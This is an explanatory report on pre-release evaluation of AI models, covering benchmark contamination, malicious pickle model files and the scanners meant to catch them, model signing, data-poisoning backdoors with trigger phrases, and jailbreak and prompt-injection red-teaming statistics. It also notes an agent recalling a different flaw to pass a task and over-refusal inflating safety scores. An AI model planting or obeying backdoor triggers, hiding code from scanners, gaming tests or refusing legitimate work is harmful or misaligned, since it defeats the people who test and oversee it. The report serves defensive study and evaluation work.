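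Statistical detectors look for subtler traces, such as a model assigning unusually high probability to the exact wording of a question. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on a model whose makers had deliberately added known test questions to its training data. When the training data contained one copy of a question, the detectors ranked it above an unseen question only 52% to 56% of the time, barely better than chance. With 64 or more copies, they did so at least 97% of the time.

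Wei and colleagues propose that developers plant a few test questions on purpose, use them to calibrate a detector, and then correct the score:

corrected score = (1/n) Σ [mᵢcᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)yᵢ]

For question i, mᵢ is the estimated probability that it leaked, cᵢ is the estimated probability that a clean model would get it right, and yᵢ is 1 if the tested model got it right and 0 otherwise. Suppose 30 of 100 questions leaked, and the model gets 27 of those right and 42 of the other 70. The raw score is 69%. Dropping the leaked questions gives 60%, which is too high if the leaked questions were harder than the rest. If a clean model would have got 40% of the leaked questions right, the corrected score is (30 × 0.4 + 42)/100 = 54%. Ten planted questions were enough to calibrate a simple detector, but estimating cᵢ took far more data. The correction is also limited by the detector's accuracy, so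 it will barely adjust for questions that leaked once.

Evaluators can check for leakage without the training data by rewriting the questions, for example with new names and numbers, and seeing whether the score falls. If the new versions are equally hard, a fall suggests that the model had memorised the originals. A steady score does not rule out leakage. When Singh reworded the tasks, exposure still added 3.2 to 10.3 points, and 2.8 to 5.6 when Singh also changed the data layout or programming interface.

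The last common method compares a model's scores on questions published before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data largely ends. The model is unlikely to have trained on the newer questions, but they may be harder or easier than the older ones, or closely resemble them, so a difference in scores is not a reliable measure of contamination. None of these methods detects when an agent looks up answers during the test. Evaluators have to read the transcripts to find those cases, and CAISI recommends using AI tools to help because spot checks can miss rare ones.

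### The ExploitBench case

*ExploitBench* (Lee, 2026) tests agents on 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. An agent gets a description of a flaw and the code that fixed it, then tries to attack the unfixed version. The grader checks for 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. In May 2026, Lee described attacks on targets this well protected as "an emerging frontier capability". By September, Astra had scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

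Even without contamination, an unreliable model can score highly on that figure, because OpenAI combines five attempts at each flaw and gives full credit if any of them reaches the top milestone. A model that succeeded once in five tries on every flaw would score 100%. The research group Epoch AI charts the average across attempts, which would be much lower for such a model.

OpenAI suspected contamination because, in one task, Astra could not build a working attack from the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different known flaw and succeeded with that one. Knowledge of old flaws helps a real attacker who finds outdated software, but not against fully updated software, and the task was not meant to measure it. ExploitGym, a similar test, guards against this by having a second AI model confirm that each attack used the intended flaw.

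OpenAI then built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI reported that Astra gained the ability to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer output tokens. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. It could not have recalled these from published reports, so they are the best evidence that its skill goes beyond memory.

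The new set therefore confirmed Astra's lead over Sol, but it did not confirm the perfect score. OpenAI gave the result as a comparison of how often each model reached the top milestone, which is a different measure from the original score, and did not estimate how much of the 100% came from recall. Twenty flaws are also a small sample. At a success rate near 50%, the sampling error is about 22 points either way. (OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached its "Critical" level in cybersecurity rested on expert-led tests as well.)

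### Saturated and retired tests

A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer be used to distinguish between them. This can happen without any contamination. SRE-Bench has 262 tasks in which a model must work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, and its makers wrote the programs privately. When OpenAI first used the test in a system card, Astra solved all but two of the tasks (99.2%) with four attempts at each, compared with 68.7% for Sol. OpenAI has already retired two older cybersecurity tests and two prompt-injection tests because of saturation.

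Scores on a test can also stop rising well below 100% if some of its questions are faulty. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 of its 500 problems, all of which o3 had failed to solve consistently. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82, had serious faults. In one, the automatic tests call a function by a name that isn't in the problem description, so they reject correct repairs. A model that failed those 82 problems and solved all the others would score 83.6%.

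Contamination can raise a model's score above such a ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a setting from a later version of the software, which the hidden tests required but the problem description did not. Near the top of the scale, scores partly reflected which models had seen the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found rarer and milder contamination.

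Retiring a test makes it harder to compare generations of models. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not directly comparable, because graders and datasets change. It changed even ExploitBench's scoring and computing setup between the Sol and Astra cards, which raised scores slightly. The usual solution is to run the previous model on the new test. This compares consecutive generations fairly, but if one generation gains 30 points on one test and the next gains 10 on another, we can't tell which improvement was bigger. Test makers can also keep some old questions to link the old and new versions. MLE-Bench Revised, a set of 72 machine-learning problems, keeps the most informative tasks from the 2024 original and replaces the rest, although the older tasks have had the most time to leak.

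### Private test sets

The most direct protection is to keep the questions private. CAISI uses its own version of CVE-Bench, a hacking test, with some private tasks added. For three of its new biology tests, OpenAI obtained unpublished laboratory results, including measurements of 411 variants of a human protein. Private tests cost more because someone must write new questions or run new experiments. They can also still leak, because an evaluator who tests a model on another company's servers has to send the questions to that company.

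The main objection to a private test is that outsiders cannot check whether the answers are right, the grading is fair or the questions suit the claim the developer bases on them. A developer that keeps its own test private writes the questions, grades the answers and reports the result itself. Public tests benefit from outside checks. Users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents could read later fixes in a project's stored history, and their reports led CAISI to search its own logs for the same behaviour.

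A neutral host can remove that conflict of interest. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is a part, launched a platform called AI Technology Evaluation. NIST (2026) invites data providers to submit unpublished datasets with a task for each, and developers to submit models. NIST runs the tests, keeps the data out of any model's training set and publishes the scores with their uncertainty on a leaderboard. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists three initial tasks, all in image analysis, from quantum science, genomics and public safety, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds. The platform opened with results from a single model.

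Readers of the leaderboard still have to trust NIST's judgement of questions they cannot see. Developers who submit successive versions could also tune their models to the published scores, a risk with any held-out set that is reused. NIST's *FAQs* caution that there are so far too few tasks to expect a model to perform similarly on new ones.

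## Checking the model's files, training data and supply chain

A test score applies to the exact files the evaluator ran. It is of little use if someone tampered with those files beforehand, or if customers later receive different ones. Developers therefore check a model much as they would any other software, starting with where its parts came from.

Few teams build every part of an AI system themselves. A company building a tumour classifier may download a general image model, fine-tune it on its own scans and run it with dozens of open-source libraries. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya et al., 2024), guidance published by NIST, recommends that developers verify the provenance (recorded origin) and integrity of acquired models, datasets and settings before using them. This catches simple tricks such as typosquatting,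 where an attacker uploads a malicious model under a name very like a popular model's. It works less well for text collected from the web, whose origin is often impossible to establish. The guidance recommends that developers document which data has no known provenance.

### Files that can run code

A file of weights needs to hold only numbers and their arrangement, but some formats can also hold instructions. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores steps for rebuilding the object, which Python carries out when someone loads the file. These steps can import and call almost any function on the machine, so an attacker can make the file call os.system to run an operating-system command of their choice. The command runs during loading, before any evaluation has started. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have found pickle models on Hugging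 Face, the largest site for sharing models, that stole login details or opened a remote connection for the attacker. The safetensors format stores only the values of the weights, so loading a file does not run any instructions from it.

In March 2025, about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The later figure excludes older repositories, so although most new models don't use pickle, people may still be downloading many old ones that do.

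PyTorch now loads pickle files in a restricted mode by default, which permits only a short list of functions. Kellas and colleagues found that 15% of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories had a model that this mode could not load. Some libraries turn it off for that reason, which leaves users relying on scanners that inspect a file without running it. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, tried three scanners on 70 kinds of malicious file and 65 kinds of harmless file:

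| Scanner | Malicious, caught | Harmless, wrongly flagged | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| Fickling | 60 | 50 | 25 |
| ModelScan | 22 | 0 | 68 |

ModelScan was right every time it gave a verdict, but it gave none for half the files, including 48 of the 70 malicious ones. A release gate should therefore treat a missing verdict as a failure. Lan and colleagues made all the files themselves, and the harmless ones that set off false alarms used features that could have run code. False alarms are also common on real models. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless models.

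Most scanners look for the names of dangerous functions, and an attacker can hide a name. In one attack that Qin and colleagues describe, the file edits Python's table of numbered shortcuts to functions, then calls os.system by its number. Their scanner, DITTO, follows how the file uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious models in the test collection and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, but the same team built the collection, and new attacks may do better against the scanner. Converting the model to safetensors is more dependable, but someone has to load the pickle file once to convert it, preferably on an isolated machine.

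### Showing that the tested model is the shipped one

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the common SHA-256. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the evaluator records the hashes of the tested files, the release system can recompute them and reject any file that does not match.

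A hash doesn't protect against an attacker who can replace both the file and the recorded hash. A digital signature does, because only the holder of the private key can sign the hash, and anyone can check the signature. Sigstore, a software signing system that *Sentry* (2025) adapts to models and datasets, ties each signature to a verified login and records it in a log. The OpenSSF Model Signing format uses Sigstore's approach to sign the hashes of all the files in a model's folder. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), enforcing the check when a server downloads a model is still manual. A valid signature shows who released the files and that nobody has changed them since, but an attacker can also validly sign a malicious model.

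Developers also have to decide which files to hash and sign. Changing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before each conversation), the template that formats the conversation, or the safeguards can change the model's behaviour, but the hash of the weights stays the same. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that signatures often leave out templates and settings. It describes an attack through these files that would fail if developers signed the whole bundle and checked it before running the model. An evaluation record also needs a hash for each part of the system that the evaluator tested.

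Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, so a model with seven billion weights shrinks from 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each to about 3.5 at 4 bits. The rounding can change the model's answers, and it always changes the hash, so a signature on the original weights does not cover the quantised file that people run. The person who quantises a public model is usually not its developer. In principle, a user could check the file by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantised models in GGUF, a widely used format, and found that none recorded all the information needed to do this. The missing part was the build environment, such as the compiler settings, which can alter the rounding.

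Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce files from four of these repositories. The published information was not enough to reproduce any of the main 4-bit files. Once they supplied two missing details, they matched seven of eight quantised files bit for bit, so better records would solve much of the problem. But an exact match shows only that nobody tampered with the conversion. Someone could have prepared the original weights so that ordinary quantisation produces a harmful model. Evaluating the quantised model itself is therefore safest.

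Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour far from the task it was meant for. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) extended earlier work in which GPT-4o, fine-tuned on deliberately insecure code, began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. A developer who fine-tunes a model for programming therefore cannot assume that earlier tests of its medical advice still hold. Booth and colleagues ask developers to retest a model whenever they retrain it or add a data source. A mismatched hash shows that something changed but not how much, so the developer has to judge whether a short comparison with the old version is enough. Customers who use a model over the internet cannot compute its hash, so they depend on the developer's word that it is the one described in the system card.

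### Libraries and access to the weights

Models run on other people's code, including libraries such as PyTorch and the software that serves answers to users. A flaw in that code can let an attacker into the machine even if the model file is clean. Teams usually list every library and its version, then compare the list with public databases of known flaws. Booth and colleagues recommend watching those databases for problems in machine-learning frameworks. A clean result means that nobody has reported a flaw in those versions, but someone could report one the next day, so teams repeat the check automatically.

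Anyone with write access to the folder holding the weights can change the model between the test and the release, and read access is enough to steal a copy. Booth and colleagues recommend indirect access only, and suggest that developers consider barring people from direct access altogether. With indirect access, an evaluator can send prompts and read answers through a controlled interface but cannot copy the files. However, an evaluator who wants to fine-tune the model or examine its internal workings needs some form of access to the weights. The guidance also suggests encryption, approval by more than one person and machines cut off from any network. RAND adds that developers should check the model code and the test data for tampering during evaluation, since someone who can edit the test answers can make a bad model pass.

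### Poisoned data and backdoors

An attacker who cannot reach a model's weights may still alter its training data, much of which comes from web pages that outsiders can edit. Data poisoning means planting examples that teach the model something its developer does not want. Prompt injection, by contrast, targets a finished model and does not change its weights. The hardest kind of poisoning to find creates a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small mark on an image.

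Held-out accuracy does not reveal a backdoor, because ordinary test examples do not contain the trigger. Suppose a tumour classifier labels every scan with a certain white patch healthy. On 18,400 test scans without the patch, it may score as well as a clean model. If one scan had the patch by chance, accuracy would fall by at most about 0.005 percentage points. The backdoor can even raise the score if the attacker poisoned the data before the developer split it at random. Some patched scans with false labels will then be in the test set, and the test will count the model's wrong answers on them as correct.

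*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the earlier view that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data. That would make the largest models the hardest to poison, because they typically train on the most text. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including all the largest, trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Within this half, the largest models trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other half, all from the two smallest sizes, trained on about 10 or 40 tokens per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained ordinary text,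 then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The researchers measured the effect by adding the trigger to 300 ordinary prompts and calculating the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) of the model's output. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the attack had required a fixed percentage of the training data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

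Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how well the trigger worked. The poisoned model did about as well on standard tests as one fine-tuned only on clean data.

The study's largest model is small by current standards, and the behaviours its backdoors triggered, producing gibberish or switching language, are easier to learn than, for example, sabotaging code for only one customer. Further training on clean data gradually weakened one of the backdoors, and the researchers did not test whether any backdoor planted in pre-training would survive realistic post-training. Still, they showed that a developer cannot assume a larger training set makes poisoning harder.

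Adding clean data can even make poisoned data take effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German. Such training can pass on a trait that doesn't appear in the data, but this copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect.

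Their explanation is that the number task and the name always appear together in the poisoned data, and the model links German to the task, which never comes up in ordinary chat. The clean lists show that the task does not go with German, which leaves the name. They express this in a simple regression model, where L is the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

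Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q, from 0 to 1, is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated data (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03. The equation matches the general pattern, but it does not explain why one of the models learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

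The same thing happened with misalignment, a more worrying trait. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at small tasks, each with a system prompt that asked only for a passing grade. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 15.7% under that prompt but was only 4.5% under a normal one. An evaluator who used only the normal prompt would have seen almost no change.

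These experiments used small models and purpose-built data, and did not cover pre-training, but they show why testing each dataset separately can give false reassurance. A developer can also train a small trial model on the full mixture, then test it with the names, templates and system prompts specific to each source. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated that screening of training data can also fail when someone writes the data to get past it.

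### Memorised personal data

Training data can also cause harm without an attacker, if the model repeats someone's address or medical history. In an extraction test, the evaluator gives the model the beginning of a training document, often 50 tokens, and checks whether it reproduces the next 50 exactly. The result is the share of documents for which it does. Many of the reproduced passages may come from software licences or famous speeches, so a privacy test has to count personal details separately and allow for those the model could have guessed.

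The result is a minimum, because a different prompt might draw out more. A single attempt per document can be especially misleading when the model picks its words partly at random. If it reveals a phone number in 1% of attempts, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it. Exact matching also misses a number written in a different format.

Developers can measure memorisation more precisely by planting invented secrets in the training data. After training, the evaluator ranks every possible secret of the same form by how probable the model finds it and calculates the exposure:

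exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

A nine-digit code has a billion possible values. If the planted code ranks first among them, its exposure is about 30 bits. If it ranks in the middle, as it typically would if the model had learned nothing, its exposure is 1 bit. Exposure measures how readily the model memorises secrets of that form when they are repeated that many times. Real records may differ in both form and number of repetitions.

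A membership test checks only whether a given record was in the training data. A record's inclusion can itself be sensitive, for example if all the records came from an HIV clinic. These tests resemble the statistical detectors for leaked test questions, which did barely better than chance when the training data held one copy of a question, so failing to detect a record is weak evidence that it is safe. RAND recommends reducing the risk before training by removing or disguising personal details and collecting less of them. Booth and colleagues suggest considering whether a model trained on sensitive records should be open only to people already allowed to see those records.

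### Priorities in the guidance

Booth and colleagues rate each task by priority. Protecting the weights, analysing data for signs of poisoning and scanning models for backdoors are high priority. Publishing hashes or signatures is medium priority, and safer file formats appear only as something to consider under a low-priority task. These ratings reflect how much each task matters for security, so they are a poor guide to how well the checks work. Comparing hashes is almost perfectly reliable, and a data-only format stops a file from running code by design, but there is no dependable way to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Souly and colleagues list detection among the problems for future research.

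RAND calls for integrity and supply-chain controls at every stage from design to operation. For training, it also recommends watching the loss for anomalies that might indicate poisoning. This could reveal a crude attack, but 250 documents are too few to change the average loss noticeably. Even if every poisoned token had a loss of 12, roughly that of a random guess among 200,000 tokens, the average loss of the 13-billion-parameter model would rise by only about 0.00002. A filter that examined each document separately could catch the gibberish, but not poison that looks ordinary, such as a list of numbers. Since a backdoor may be discovered only after release, developers also need a way to withdraw the model. Booth and colleagues ask them to set criteria in advance for when to stop using it and return to an earlier version.

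## Attacking the model and its safeguards before release

A model with clean files and clean training data can still do harm if someone gives it the right input. A jailbreak is an input that an attacker, in this case the user, uses to get a model to provide help its developer trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and the agent follows them while working on the user's task, so the user is usually the victim. Before release, developers have people and programs play the attacker, which is called red-teaming.

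### Targets and attackers

Any result depends on which part of the system the testers attacked. Astra's first layer of protection is the model's own refusals. Behind them, OpenAI runs a fast classifier that picks out messages about biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower model, the safety reasoner, which blocks high-risk answers. For riskier uses, other classifiers monitor the model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and can pause the output for a separate check of whether it is harmful. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts that keep triggering these systems.

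Multiplying the failure rates of layers tested separately can underestimate how many attacks get through the whole system, because the layers may fail on the same attacks. Suppose a model refuses 90% of a set of attacks, a fast classifier sends 95% of harmful conversations to a safety reasoner, and the reasoner blocks 90% of those. The two monitors together then catch 85.5%. If they fail independently of the refusals, 10% × 14.5%, or about 1.5%, of the attacks get through. But the wording that gets an attack past the refusals may also hide its subject from the classifier, and in the worst case the full 10% get through. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely, but testers can only find out whether that worked by attacking the whole system.

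OpenAI also tests the monitors by themselves, using borderline conversations from real traffic, cases its investigators want the system to catch, and synthetic examples. The resulting scores apply only where the monitors run. Another OpenAI monitor, which looks for agents acting outside their user's instructions, doesn't cover one of the company's developer interfaces. For some requests on another interface, it can raise an alert but cannot pause the conversation.

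A fixed set of prompts is the easiest attack to run. A developer can use the same set on every checkpoint and compare the scores, but the prompts can't adapt to the model's answers as an automated attacker can. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. It trained against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time, and the training took as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human red-teamers did, and OpenAI used it to make GPT-5.6 and then Astra more resistant. Hired experts are slower, but they bring their own ideas, and firms that return for several releases get to know the developer's policies and safeguards.

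Attackers also differ in what they know. An ordinary user sees only the answers. The outside firms that tested Astra had grey-box access, meaning they could also see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. OpenAI's own red-teamers could read the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and the internal safeguard policies. A failed attack is more reassuring when the attacker knew more. But a weakness that OpenAI found with inside knowledge might have taken an outsider much longer to find.

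### Known attacks

OpenAI's fixed set consists of prompts that attacker models, including GPT-Red, wrote to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI ran it on the bare model. These are the shares of attacks that the two models refused, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% (3.6–8.1) | 97.3% (95.6–98.7) |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% (7.4–13.5) | 98.2% (96.8–99.5) |
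| Violence, moderate | 21.6% (17.6–25.7) | 94.7% (92.5–96.8) |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% (43.2–53.3) | 98.3% (96.9–99.5) |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% (53.9–64.1) | 91.5% (88.4–94.4) |

The confidence intervals are far apart in every category, so luck in the choice of prompts cannot explain the improvement. The origin of the prompts explains some of it, because attacks written to beat older models will work better on older models. Sol's 5.8% does not mean that it helps with 94% of dangerous biology requests in ordinary use, and a set written to beat Astra would make Astra look worse. The confidence intervals do not account for this, because they describe only how much the score might change with more prompts of the same kind. Even on these prompts, Astra failed to refuse about one cyber attack in twelve.

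Astra might also have learned to recognise the style of the attackers in its training. To check, OpenAI took half the prompts in each category from a held-out attacker, which had produced none of the training data. It reports only the combined refusal rate, but this gives a minimum for the held-out half. Astra refused 91.5% of cyber prompts overall, so even if it refused every one from the familiar attacker, it must have refused 83% of the held-out ones. The same calculation gives a minimum of 94.6% for high-risk biology. Most of the robustness therefore carried over to an attacker that Astra had not trained against.

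OpenAI used other held-out attackers for multi-turn conversations, in which the attacker probes the model and adapts to its answers. It scored these by the worst case, so when the attacker is allowed n attacks, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra again did better than earlier models.

### Success over repeated attempts

Real attackers can usually try again, so evaluators report attack success within k attempts. This is the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts works. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, then

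success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The best-known figures of this kind for prompt injection come from Gray Swan, a company that runs recurring public contests with AISI and several large developers, including OpenAI. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), contestants try to make agents take irreversible harmful actions, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a contest in which people attacked 13 models whose names were disguised. Contestants saw how the agent reacted to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, so they submitted the ones they thought promising.

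For Astra, Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks from contests held in the first four months of 2026. OpenAI reports an estimated success rate within 15 attempts of 8.5% for Astra, with safeguards enabled, and 27.0% for Sol. If all scenarios were equally hard and all attempts independent, the formula would give the chance per attempt:

Astra: p = 1 − (1 − 0.085)^(1/15) ≈ 0.6%

Sol: p = 1 − (1 − 0.270)^(1/15) ≈ 2.1%

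But scenarios are rarely equally hard. Suppose that in 8.5% of them the first attempt always works on Astra, and in the rest no attempt ever does. The success rate within 15 attempts is still 8.5%, but the average chance per attempt is now also 8.5%, about 14 times the converted figure. After 100 attempts, the attacker would have succeeded in 45% of the scenarios if they were equally hard, but still only 8.5% if they were divided this way. If each scenario has its own fixed chance of success, the true values lie somewhere between these extremes, but we can't work out where from the 15-attempt figure alone. OpenAI also charts the rates within 1 and 10 attempts, which are a better guide than any conversion.

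Results in an Anthropic system card from February 2026 show how far off the conversion can be. VentureBeat reported that, in a test of an agent using a graphical interface without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If all the scenarios had been equally hard, a 17.8% chance per attempt would have produced a success rate of about 95% within 15 attempts and nearly 100% within 200. Working backward from 78.6%, the formula gives a chance of 0.8% per attempt, less than a twentieth of the measured rate. Either some scenarios were much harder than others, or the later attempts mostly repeated earlier failures. With safeguards, 57.1% of attacks still succeeded within 200 attempts, so the safeguards stopped only about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

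Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let the chance of success vary between requests. They assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large numbers of attempts, this allows an evaluator to project the rate within n attempts to a larger number N:

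success within N ≈ 1 − (1 − success within n) × (n/N)^α

The smaller α is, the more slowly the rate rises. An α of about 0.29 and a β of about 1.35 reproduce both of Anthropic's figures without safeguards. With those values, going from 200 to 1,000 attempts would raise the rate only from 78.6% to about 87%. This fit doesn't test the method, since two parameters can be chosen to fit two figures. Feng and colleagues tested it by using 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts. Their average error was less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The one that worked less often on a single attempt was ahead by the fifteenth, so a ranking at one number of attempts may not hold at another.

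How many attempts an attacker gets depends on the attack. Someone who tries repeated jailbreaks from one account may lose the account, while planting instructions on a popular web page gives the attacker a new attempt each time another person's agent reads it. At a success rate of 0.6% per attempt, the lowest average consistent with Astra's result, 1,000 agents reading such pages would lead to about six successful attacks. The real figure could be lower, because Gray Swan selected the attacks, or higher, because nobody had designed them against Astra.

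Astra's improvement looks much larger in OpenAI's internal tests with GPT-Red, where the failure rate on hidden instructions fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. That is a factor of 18, compared with about three in the Gray Swan test. The tests differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the larger improvement is that OpenAI had trained Astra against GPT-Red.

### Deciding what counts as a success

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of attack on three small open models and scored the results in several ways. One kind of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when another AI model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. Many of the replies neither refused nor answered. In a sample of 50, 31 just repeated the request.

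A judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 0.5% of safe replies as harmful, and each scenario is attempted 15 times, a model that never fails will appear to fail in about 7% of scenarios. Evaluators therefore need to check the judge on the whole procedure, including the choice of the worst reply, as well as on single replies.

Repeating a request can reveal failures that a single attempt misses. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, without a jailbreak. An AI judge found no harmful answers when the model replied once to each request, but with 100 replies to each, it found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

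### Searching for new jailbreaks

Later training can reopen a weakness that a developer has fixed. OpenAI therefore reran old jailbreaks on Astra with its safeguards in place and reports no material regressions. For cybersecurity, a jailbreak counted as successful if the model could still build working attacks in ExploitBench. Neither the old jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them led to a successful attack.

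OpenAI then searched for new jailbreaks and found some that got Astra to help develop exploits. It added defences against them. One measured part of its automated red-teaming used computing power equivalent to about 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100 chip, or 1,000 of these chips running for more than eight days. This figure covers only the model under attack, not the attacking models.

Four private firms also tried to jailbreak Astra and found nothing that met the severity criteria. OpenAI judges severity by first assessing how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks, then how much of the model's ability remains, since an input that gets past the safeguards may also leave the model too impaired to be useful. For cybersecurity, OpenAI runs a quick screening on part of ExploitBench, followed by the full test. Astra gets a perfect score on ExploitBench without a jailbreak, so the benchmark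 can't rank it against a better model, but any lower score under a jailbreak shows how much ability the model has lost.

The two results are compatible. The firms had less information than OpenAI's own team, and a jailbreak can draw out some help with an exploit without meeting the severity criteria. OpenAI's discoveries are the stronger evidence, because each one proves that the version tested had a weakness, although fixing it creates a new version that also needs testing. The firms' failure is harder to interpret. Red-teamers do not choose attacks at random, so an evaluator cannot use their failures to estimate what share of attacks would work. With a random sample, 300 failures in 300 attacks would give 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such attacks work. An attacker also needs only one jailbreak that works across many requests. The result is best understood as a rough lower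 bound on the effort needed to find a serious jailbreak, since firms with this much skill, time and access did not find one. It would be more informative if OpenAI had published the hours the firms spent.

OpenAI's stated aim is consistent with that reading. It thinks every model of this type probably has some universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests without redesign, and it tries to make them hard to find.

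Testing before release can miss jailbreaks, as it did with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a jailbreak had prompted US export controls on the models, and that a new classifier blocks that jailbreak in over 99% of cases. This block rate is reassuring for that technique, but an attacker who can keep trying may still succeed.

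People can also disagree about whether something is a jailbreak. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have found one, but Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic has since published a list of the cyber harms its classifiers are and are not designed to prevent, and a draft scale of jailbreak severity. OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common rating system. Until that system exists, similar statements from the two companies may mean different things. Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which doesn't rule out less severe ones. The four firms that tested Astra used OpenAI's criteria.

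Prompt-injection results are also hard to compare. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. OpenAI's September figures come from a particular selection of attacks. Ranking the two results would require testing both models against the same attacks, with the same number of attempts.

### Harmless requests that the safeguards block

A system that refused every request would pass all the jailbreak tests. OpenAI notes that some of the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in Astra's family, may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, even legitimate ones. Evaluators therefore need to test the system on harmless requests as well, with the same safeguards in place.

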